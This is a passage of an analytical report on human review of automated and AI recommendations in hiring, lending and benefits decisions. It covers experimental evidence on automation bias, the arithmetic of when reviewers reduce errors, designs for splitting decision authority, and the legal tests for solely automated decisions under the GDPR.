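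Some of the gap arises because the two teams counted different things. The European figure is the chance of picking one person over another, while the American figure is the share of short lists in which one group had the majority. Accepting both recommended candidates was enough to determine which group that was.

Warning reviewers about a bias may not make them rely less on the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues told their reviewers that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account, and the reviewers still followed it as often as the fair one. But Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. Noticing a bias for oneself may have more effect than reading about it in the instructions.

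Ordinary approve-or-reject work often resembles the American task more than the European one. The reviewer sees the recommendation as one word or colour, has a queue to clear and faces no personal consequences for agreeing. We should therefore expect recommendations to have the most influence on borderline files, where the record gives the reviewer no strong reason to disagree.

### Whether a better AI makes a worse reviewer

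A third experiment comes closest to approve-or-reject work, because recruiters judged one application at a time and said yes or no to an interview. It also tested whether people stop paying attention when a system is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a simple economic model of this problem.

In the model, a recruiter can accept the recommendation or make an effort to check it, and checking always reveals the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of checking takes away 0.2, so that checking is worth 0.8. If a recommendation has a 75 per cent chance of being right, accepting it is worth 0.75, so the recruiter checks and the decision is always right. If the chance is 85 per cent, accepting is worth 0.85, so the recruiter doesn't check and 15 per cent of decisions are wrong. In this example, the more accurate AI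 leads to worse decisions, although the recruiter behaves sensibly throughout, like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model who accepts a better-informed subordinate's proposal.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job, purely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answer was known even for applicants the recruiters rejected. Most real decisions are hard to assess because such outcomes are missing. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

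Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The table gives results for the last 32 applications. The figures for recruiters who had AI are adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Help | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
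|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| AI with 75% accuracy | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| AI with 85% accuracy | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| AI with over 99% accuracy | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85 per cent AI became inattentive, while those with the weaker AI stayed alert. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, a statistically clear difference that partly supports this conclusion. The evidence on accuracy is less convincing. The accuracy of the two groups' yes-or-no decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. A clearer gap appears only on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were, and its statistical significance is borderline.

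The same figures also support a nearly opposite reading, in which recruiters with good AI overrode it too often. Out of 100 applications, the AI got 85 right, so recruiters who accepted every recommendation would also have got 85 right. Instead, they overrode it on about 26 and got about 74 right, so about 8 of the overrides must have corrected a mistake and about 18 must have introduced one.

Even the recruiters with the nearly perfect AI, who knew that it was right more than 99 per cent of the time, overrode it on about 15 applications in 100, almost always wrongly. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it might be better for the human to be asleep at the wheel. On accuracy alone, recruiters in this experiment would usually have done better to accept the AI's recommendation.

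The results for the weaker AI are harder to interpret. Recruiters who used it departed from its recommendations on about 47 applications in 100, yet were about as accurate as the AI alone. If both figures are right, they caught nearly all of its mistakes and introduced about as many of their own. That is hard to believe of people who were right only 72 per cent of the time unaided, so the 53 per cent agreement rate in the table deserves some caution.

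This exposes the economic model's weak assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the right answer. Extra effort helps only if the reviewer's own judgement or information is good enough to improve on the system. More experienced recruiters gained more from the weaker AI than less experienced ones did, but less from the nearly perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experts being more willing to think for themselves, which is useful when the system is often wrong but harmful when it isn't.

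Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Workers identified 52 to 61 per cent of the right people on their own, and the two trained models identified 78 to 89 per cent. Seeing a trained model's picks raised the workers' share to 61 to 75 per cent, still below the models' own results.

This seems to be the usual outcome when people and AI make decisions together. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The combinations generally beat people working alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and the combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to beat the stronger of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI.

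These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little direct evidence about current models. The effect of human review on accuracy should still depend on whether the reviewer or the model is more accurate alone, which makes review harder to justify on accuracy grounds as models improve. But most of the experiments did not test how review affects applicants with unusual circumstances, or whether anyone would notice if the system began treating one group badly.

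### Reviewers at work

Experiments last an hour at most, and participants' employers are not watching. Records from real workplaces avoid both problems but introduce another, because reviewers there usually choose for themselves when to rely on the system.

Jobindex gives its recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters then contact about 15 to 25 people, either from the list or from their own searches of the CV database. Recruiters do not see candidates' names, photographs or gender. Of the 58,765 vacancies that Kaya and Bogers analysed, recruiters looked at the recommendations for 37,070 and skipped them for the other 21,695. The table compares the selection rates for women and men.

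| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The system alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |

Recruiters and AI together produced the most gender-balanced lists. When recruiters looked at the recommendations, the candidates they took from the system's list had a gender ratio of 0.79, and those they then found themselves had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations first made the recruiters' later searches more balanced.

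That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because vacancies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Recruiters decided whether to consult the system partly based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. The ratio also varies between kinds of work, and was 0.37 in telecommunications and 1.13 in translation, for example. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, their own selections would look less balanced even if the list had no effect on whom they chose.

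The system's lists suggest that something like this happened. The ratio among all 100 recommended candidates was 0.66 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, and 0.64 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 where they skipped it. The system produced its list before the recruiter decided whether to look, so the gap of about 0.05 between viewed and skipped lists must come from differences between the vacancies. That gap is at least as large as the gap of 0.04 between the two groups of recruiters. Differences between the vacancies could therefore explain the whole apparent benefit of combining recruiters with AI.

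A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters looked at the list, the candidates they chose from it had a ratio of 0.79, whereas automatically contacting the system's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71. So these reviewers corrected some of the imbalance, unlike the participants who copied biased recommendations in the American experiment. Jobindex's data do not show who was hired, so we can't tell whether the recruiters also picked better candidates.

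Reviewers did less well in another study of hiring, which measured how long people stayed in the job. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test marked each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against its recommendation. After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15 per cent longer. But managers who made more exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, hired employees who left sooner.

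If managers had mostly overridden the test because they knew something it had missed, their exceptions should have turned out well. The result suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error. It does not mean that every exception was a mistake, and length of employment is only one sign of a good hire. The study is also compatible with the Jobindex figures, because reviewers can make a list more balanced by gender and still be poor judges of who will stay.

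In lending, the reviewer may have no authority to make an exception. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how German banks divide the work. Front-desk staff take the application and help the customer complete it. The bank's system, which mostly applies fixed if-then rules, then returns green for approval, red for rejection or yellow for an unclear case. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority to decide the clear cases. Yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who examines the finances and makes the final decision.

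Authority here is split, so it makes little sense to ask how often "the human" overrides the system. In a green or red case, the system has effectively made the decision, and the employee who meets the customer explains it. Only the analyst really reviews cases, and only those the system has marked as unclear.

In practice, the boundary is less rigid than the colours suggest. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. The adviser had not expected the bank to be able to offer them one, but a colleague found their situation understandable and said to process the application manually. The exception depended on the adviser thinking to ask and the colleague being willing to help, so parents with the same finances but a less persistent adviser might not have got a mortgage.

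HIIG also found that some employees did not know whether their bank's system used fixed rules or AI, or what its limitations were. They may accept its recommendations too readily or distrust them too much. The case study relies on interviews, so it does not show how common either reaction is, or whether the analysts' decisions are better than the system's would have been.

### What changes reviewers' behaviour

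Deployers can change the order in which reviewers see information, the explanations they get, the time they have and what they learn about the results. The evidence for each of these changes is patchy, and people recommend them more confidently than it supports.

In the American experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before reading any CVs, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first made choices that were about 13 per cent less stereotyped. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the result is promising but does not prove that taking the test first reduces stereotyping.

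A more direct change would be to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the recommendation. None of the experiments described here compared this with showing the recommendation first, but it would at least give the deployer a record of reviewers' independent decisions and how often the recommendation changed them. Reviewers would have to read every file properly, which would remove much of the time the system saves.

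**Explanations.** The European reviewers had an explanation for every grade, broken down by characteristic, but still made little use of the advice. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance, depending on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. An explanation is most likely to help when the reviewer can check it against the record. If the explanation is that a receipt is missing, a manager who can open the file can check within seconds. The manager in Microsoft's expense exercise cannot do this, because they receive neither the rationale nor the receipt.

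At Jobindex, the ratio of women to men rose from 0.73 among candidates whose summaries recruiters viewed to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think that closer scrutiny made the selection fairer. They also suspect that heavy workloads explain some of the month-to-month changes, because recruiters have instructions to spend less time on each job in busy periods. But they did not test the effect of time experimentally, and Dell'Acqua's results suggest that extra time may help only a little. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% more time on each application than those working alone, but their accuracy was only about three percentage points higher. Whether that improvement justifies the extra time depends on the consequences of each mistake.

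In interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues after the European experiment, professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases.

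Recommending feedback is sensible, but the evidence that it works is limited. Dell'Acqua told recruiters whether they were right after each of the first 12 applications, and reports that those with the weaker AI learned to work with it better. However, their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, so they showed no sign of further improvement once the feedback stopped.

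Feedback from real cases can also mislead loan officers, because they hear about the defaults they allowed but not about the good borrowers they turned away. Over time, this could make them more reluctant to approve anyone the system has rejected. Deployers can partly correct for this by mixing in files for which they already know the right answer, as Dell'Acqua did with applicants whose maths had been tested. For loans, those files could come from a sample of applicants approved at random, like the one Kozodoi and colleagues used.

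## Advisory, binding or split: who should hold the decision

A deployer can also use files with known answers to test whether its reviewers reduce errors. Even careful reviewers can make a good system worse, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out when this happens.

### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. After review, *e*(1 − *c*) of the cases are still wrong and *w*(1 − *e*) are newly wrong. Together these come to less than *e* only if:

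*ce* > *w*(1 − *e*)

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of those errors but also overturn 5 per cent of the 900 correct outputs, which creates 45 new errors. The total is now 105, so review has made things slightly worse. The system was right nine times as often as it was wrong, so overturning even a small share of its correct outputs created more errors than the reviewers corrected.

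Rearranged, the condition is *c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, which gets harder to meet as the system improves.

| System's error rate | *c* must be more than this many times *w* | Highest *w* that does no harm if *c* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

For the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who used the 85 per cent accurate AI, *c* was about 2.5 times *w*, well short of the 5.7 times needed.

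Like the agreement rate, the override rate alone isn't enough to calculate *c* and *w*. The reviewers in the worked example were right in 40 of their 85 overrides, but another team with the same override rate could be right in 80.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency is an example from the other end of the scale. Its MIDAS software accused claimants of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of people who did not reply. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit found 93 per cent of these fully automated accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Still, almost any reviewer will help when a system is wrong 93 per cent of the time, because there are few correct outputs to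 wrongly overturn.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is rarely right. Suppose the 100 errors in the first example are 50 wrongful rejections and 50 wrongful approvals. Reviewers correct 30 of the wrongful rejections and 10 of the wrongful approvals. They also make 45 new errors, of which 35 are wrongful approvals and 10 are wrongful rejections.

| | Wrongful rejections | Wrongful approvals | Total |
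|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| After review | 30 | 75 | 105 |

If a wrongful rejection does twice as much harm as a wrongful approval, review lowers the weighted total from 150 to 135, so it is worthwhile. This holds whenever a wrongful rejection does more than 1.25 times as much harm. If the reviewers had been stricter than the system instead of more lenient, the extra weight on wrongful rejections would have counted against review.

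The lender from the earlier sections would disagree. It loses €9,000 on a wrongful approval and forgoes only €1,000 on a wrongful rejection, so this review raises its losses from €500,000 to €705,000. Review lowers the combined losses of the lender and applicants only if each wrongly rejected applicant loses more than €10,250 by going without the loan. A deployer therefore has to decide whose losses to count before asking whether review works.

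The formula also leaves out reviewers' time. Suppose a better team corrects 60 of the 100 errors and introduces 18, for a net gain of 42. If each of the 1,000 reviews costs €5, the deployer pays about €119 for every error it avoids. That is a low price for avoiding an error on a mortgage, but poor value for most expense claims. Review also makes applicants wait longer.

### Reasons to let the recommendation bind

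Speed is the most obvious benefit of a binding recommendation, and it doesn't depend on how good the reviewers are. Approved applicants get most of this benefit. Rejected applicants can appeal or apply elsewhere sooner, but that matters less than whether the rejection was right. Speed is therefore a much better argument for automatic approval than for automatic rejection.

Software can also be more consistent than a group of reviewers, because a fixed rule always gives the same answer on the same loan file, while two loan officers may disagree. Language models don't automatically share this advantage, as the erratic CV scores in Roy and colleagues' tests showed. A fixed rule that misjudges an applicant will also repeat the mistake every time it assesses the same file.

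Testing is a stronger argument for making recommendations binding. A deployer can run 10,000 old files through its software, change the cut-off and run them again, which it can't do with its loan officers. If the recommendation is binding, this tests the actual decisions, but if staff review it, the deployer has to test the software and the reviewers together. Missing outcomes for rejected applicants limit both kinds of test, but the binding system is still much easier to study.

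The last argument for a binding recommendation is that it leaves no room for a reviewer's prejudice. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence from US courts that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. A binding recommendation removes the reviewer's bias but leaves any bias in the system, so the argument depends on which is worse. At Jobindex, recruiters choosing from the system's list made the selection more balanced. A deployer can compare approval rates across groups before and after review to see whether its own reviewers widen or narrow the gap.

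### Reasons for a person to decide

Two common arguments for human decision rights are that the system may lack relevant facts and that it may misjudge unusual cases. Both depend on reviewers being more accurate than the system on at least some files. Other arguments hold even if reviewers are less accurate.

A loan file may show three missed payments but not the hospital stay that explains them. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example in which software estimates a treatment's risk as if the patient can have a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses them. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate. Reviewers who are worse than the system on average can still help in such cases, as long as they leave the other files alone. But they need a way to learn the missing fact. A reviewer who sees only the fields the software uses and cannot contact the applicant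 usually has nothing to add.

Unusual cases are hard for statistical systems because their training data contains few examples. A human reviewer may not have seen many either, but can ask what a rule is for and whether it makes sense in this case, such as when a nurse's licence renewal is still in the post. This argument for human review was stronger when the alternative was a credit score. A current language model can also read a letter of explanation and take a rule's purpose into account, so deployers should now test whether their reviewers handle unusual cases better.

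Applicants may also want a person to hear them out. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns about problems at home and offers a later deadline. The conversation is valuable partly because it leads to a better decision and partly because somebody listened to the student. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this argument, in which a human decision is more respectful simply because it is human, from a weaker one, in which the person has to do something useful, such as considering the applicant's circumstances or letting them contest the result. The weaker version is more convincing, because it is hard to see how an applicant gains any dignity from a stranger clicking "confirm".

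A person can also give reasons and answer questions about them. This helps most when the system produces an opaque score rather than applying a fixed rule, which often gives a clearer reason than a person would. It also requires the reviewer to know the real reason. If the reviewer followed a score and made up an explanation afterwards, the applicant may spend weeks contesting a ground that had nothing to do with the decision. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human's presence could make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the explanation is accurate.

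Finally, a person may notice when a system starts making the same mistake in thousands of cases. Someone who sees twenty strange rejections in one morning can report the problem, even if they usually make worse decisions than the system. This works only if reviewers are paying attention and somebody acts on their reports.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how human review can fail. From 2016 to 2019 it compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A small team studying a sample of notices each week might have caught the problem sooner, without needing the authority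 to decide every case. The risk of mass error is therefore a stronger reason to have people monitor the system than to have them decide each case.

### Nine jobs for one reviewer

Companies and legislators often add a person to a process without saying what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles. They state what some of these roles require, and the other requirements in the right-hand column follow from their descriptions of the roles.

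| Role | What the person does | What the role requires |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, adapts the result to the circumstances or counters bias | Power to change the result, and better judgement or information on those cases |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | A way to stop it, and practice in working without it |
| Justificatory | Explains the decision | Insight into how the system reached it |
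| Dignitary | Shows the applicant respect | Real attention to the applicant's case |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Power, information, judgement and time |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone has done something about automation | Presence |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Cases that wait for a person |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software might replace | Presence |
| Interface | Helps people use the system and understand its results | Skill with people, but no authority |

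One person can fill several roles, but problems arise when a deployer provides for one role and claims that the person fills another. The front-desk staff in HIIG's case study of German banks fill an interface role for clear cases, but a customer could easily assume that they made the decision. Crootof and colleagues also note that professionals often defend their jobs by saying they catch errors. If errors are the real concern, better software might be the solution, even if it eliminates jobs.

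Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that because software is fast and consistent and people are flexible, combining them will give all three qualities. In practice, the person may slow the software down and add prejudice, while the software's pace leaves the person no time to think. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or machines should decide. They want rule-makers to state the human reviewer's role first and then regulate the whole system, including the reviewer's training, screen and organisation.

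### Green's objection

Green goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveys 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green finds that the policies share two flaws.

People mostly can't do what policies requiring human review ask of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and are poor at telling the two apart. Human review therefore creates a false sense of security. If everyone believes that a reviewer will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a system that nobody would accept without one. The agency's leaders can then blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

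In Green's best example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, when deciding sentences. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. A bank that says its recommendation "only informs" its loan officers has the same problem. If the recommendation is worth paying for, it must be changing some of their decisions, and the bank should know which ones.

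Green recommends fixing a system that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, or no longer using it. After MIDAS, Michigan instead settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That was an improvement on automated accusations, but the agency also needed to make its accusations more accurate, because 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed were wrong.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than simply removing the reviewers. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the software was. For other uses, suitability would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well it has performed in rigorous, transparent tests relative to the stakes.

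| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people decide, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Any plan that combines people with an algorithm also needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the staff who will do the job, then monitoring after launch. In a second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's case and can refuse permission.

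The first stage would suit a private company well. A lender could measure *c* and *w* in a trial before launch and publish or file the results. But democratic approval has no obvious counterpart there. A regulator or the firm's employee representatives could review the case, but neither speaks for applicants the way an elected council speaks for residents.

Some researchers think Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence as mixed and points to studies in which operators caught automated errors. Green's own article cites one, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. So we can conclude only that a deployer shouldn't assume its reviewers are effective without testing them.

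Another reply is that oversight can take several forms, some of them easier than spotting errors file by file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes "handover", in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as less demanding than detecting its errors. It also separates real-time review of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Much of Green's evidence concerns people judging individual outputs, so it is less relevant to whether an analyst can notice a pattern across cases, such as rejections doubling in a month.

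The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that reviewers may be biased or mistaken and proposes safeguards against this, an approach called "institutionalised distrust". As the EDPS describes it, organisations would justify each system in a detailed report, rotate reviewers, have several people share decisions, keep mandates narrow, allow challenges in court and publish tests of how well the oversight works. This overlaps with Green's plan but focuses more on controlling the reviewers.

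Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may rely too heavily on AI and lack time or knowledge, but the extra safeguard still seems preferable to them, at least from a regulator's point of view. This is the weakest of the replies because they treat review as something that can only add protection, and the example with 105 errors shows otherwise.

### Ways to split authority

Splitting authority is worth considering because the arguments for binding recommendations are strongest for clear approvals, while those for human decisions are strongest for rejections and unusual cases. However, every way of splitting it leaves some errors that no reviewer will see.

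**Automatic approval, human rejection.** Suppose that only recommended rejections go to the reviewers in the last worked example, and that they treat those files exactly as before. They correct 30 wrongful rejections and create 35 wrongful approvals. That leaves 20 wrongful rejections and 85 wrongful approvals, compared with 30 and 75 when they reviewed every file. The total is still 105, but the reviewers do half the work if the system recommended rejecting half of the applicants. Applicants do better, while the deployer bears more of the errors.

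Reviewers in this arrangement know that the system has marked every file they receive for rejection. They may come to expect weak applications and stop looking for good ones. A deployer could mix in some approved files without labels, which would also show how often reviewers reject people the system would have accepted.

**Routing by confidence** lets the system decide the cases it is sure about and sends the rest to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a version that uses conformal prediction, in which the system returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The system decides if the set contains only "approve" or only "reject", and a person decides if it contains both.

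Having people review only the cases the system is unsure about can help a lot. If errors are concentrated in those cases, it helps more than making the reviewers modestly more accurate. Suppose the system is unsure about 200 of its 1,000 cases, and those 200 contain 75 of its 100 errors. Reviewers who correct 40 per cent of the errors they see could wrongly overturn up to 24 per cent of the correct outputs before they add more errors than they remove. If they reviewed all 1,000 cases, the limit would be 4.4 per cent.

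The other 25 errors are among the confident decisions, which nobody reviews. The 95 per cent guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a system can meet it overall and still miss it badly for a small group of applicants. The EDPS lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases, because a system may not detect that a case is unusual or may have no mechanism for passing it on. Checking a random sample of confident decisions would reveal some of these errors, although usually after the applicant has received the answer.

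**The reviewer records a decision before seeing the recommendation.** Green cites experiments in which prompting people in this way improved joint decisions, and the EDPS suggests it for work that isn't urgent. It also produces two separate opinions, which is useful even if neither is very reliable. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 74 cases in 100 and be wrong in only two of those. In the 26 cases where they disagree, the system will be right in 18 and the reviewer in eight.

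Agreement therefore suggests that a decision is right, and disagreement shows which files a second person should check. The real figures would be less favourable, since files that are hard for the software are often hard for people too. Someone also has to decide how to resolve disagreements. If the reviewer's view always prevails, the final decisions are no better than the reviewer's own, while always following the system makes the review pointless. Because someone must read every file, this design makes most sense where each decision matters a great deal.

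**Splitting by stakes.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining levels of oversight, with a person deciding any case that exceeds a set value or affects vulnerable people. Microsoft's €300 rule for expense claims is a simple version of this. Value is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to harm, because a €500 loan may matter more to one applicant than a €20,000 loan does to another.

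For loans, jobs and insurance claims, the best starting point looks like letting the system approve automatically and leaving rejections to people, provided that the deployer can tolerate some wrongful approvals and the reviewers can contact applicants. Approved applicants get a quick answer, and reviewers spend their time on possible rejections, which can harm applicants. None of the experiments described so far compared these designs with one another, so the case for this one rests on arithmetic and on who bears the harm. Where a wrongful approval is also dangerous, as with a loan that the borrower can't repay, people need to review some approvals too.

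### Authority and effort

People may work harder when their decision counts, but the discussion so far has assumed that reviewers' skill is the same whoever holds the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model in which a company can give the final say to an AI, whose choices are closer to what the company wants, or to an employee, who has more reason to investigate if the choice is theirs.

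Suppose an AI with the final say makes the right hiring decision 85 times in 100. Managers with the final say look into candidates more carefully and could get 92 right, but favouring people like themselves leads them to make five more mistakes, which leaves 87. The company does better by letting the managers decide. If the AI improves to 90, the company should give it the final say, and can then expect the managers to stop investigating candidates.

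Miller (2020), in a Stanford article about the research, describes the four kinds of AI in the model. "Replacement" AI is good enough to decide alone. "Unreliable" AI has the final say but fails often enough to keep people alert. "Augmentation" AI advises people who keep the decision, for example by ranking loan applications. "Antagonistic" AI also leaves the decision with people, but its recommendations conflict with their preferences, so they have to work to get their way. In Miller's hiring example, an unbiased AI might push a biased manager to read every application to find a case for the candidate they already preferred, which doesn't help the company reduce bias. If the company lets the AI overrule the manager instead, the manager may stop trying.

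In the model, a company that needs its employees' effort may rationally invest less in making the AI reliable. Applicants would have good reason to object, since they bear many of the extra errors. The result is also theoretical, and it depends on reviewers being able to find useful information the system doesn't already have. If they can't, there is little point in motivating them.

A reviewer who holds the decision may also find that working it out independently isn't worth the effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models the same choice as Dell'Acqua, between accepting the AI's answer and making an effort, but with a reviewer whose own answer can be wrong. Suppose the reviewer would be right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 85 per cent, a right answer is worth €1 to the reviewer, and the effort of working it out is equivalent to losing 10 cents. The extra accuracy is worth only 5 cents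 to them, so they accept the AI's answer even though their own is more likely to be right. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions, which in this example would have to be more than 5 cents. A deployer should try this only where its reviewers are more accurate than the AI, because otherwise the bonus would encourage them to add errors.

### What makes a reviewer's authority real

A reviewer needs time, information, training, the power to change the outcome and the freedom to disagree without penalty. These overlap with four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. If a deployer leaves one out, the others may achieve little.

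Time is the easiest to check. A reviewer with 200 files in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, including those that need a phone call. Because agreeing with a recommendation takes seconds, the deployer should set the workload by how long it takes to disagree with one properly.

Reviewers should be able to see the underlying record as well as the system's summary of it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority to AI and argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain control even when managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says that approval in research teams is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override or escalate the recommendation. The right to ask for checks matters a great deal in lending and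 insurance because it lets reviewers find facts missing from the record.

Training should include examples of the system getting things wrong. The EDPS cites research in which seeing such failures reduced automation bias, although Green notes that training does not eliminate it. Practice can also continue on the job, as it does in X-ray security screening, where Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows operators whether they caught them. A deployer could do the same with files for which it already knows the right answer, and use the results to update its estimates of *c* and *w*.

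Some override buttons give people little power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. In Microsoft's longer expense example, a later AI stage can reverse the manager's approval, so the manager has the power to refuse a claim but not to grant it.

A reviewer's freedom to disagree depends mostly on their managers. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

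Smaller penalties can have the same effect. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, and Green lists this among the measures that researchers should evaluate. It may prevent careless overrides, but a busy reviewer will learn to agree if agreeing takes one click while overriding takes a form and a talk with a supervisor. Asking for a one-line reason in both cases would make the effort more equal and give the deployer a record of why its reviewers agreed.

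## When the law treats a decision as made by a person

A record of why reviewers agreed with a recommendation is also useful legal evidence. Several laws give people extra rights over automated decisions. To fall outside those laws, a deployer may have to show that its reviewers really make the decisions, and an employee's click is usually not enough to show this.

Some of the tests depend on whether the decision was solely automated, others on how much the software's output influenced it or on what the reviewer was able to do. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring case that is useful for comparing them. A recruiting manager can see each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green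 candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. We assume here that the manager has the authority to put any candidate through.

### Whether the decision was solely automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

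Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if a bank merely pays someone to confirm every refusal. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their review must be more than a token gesture.

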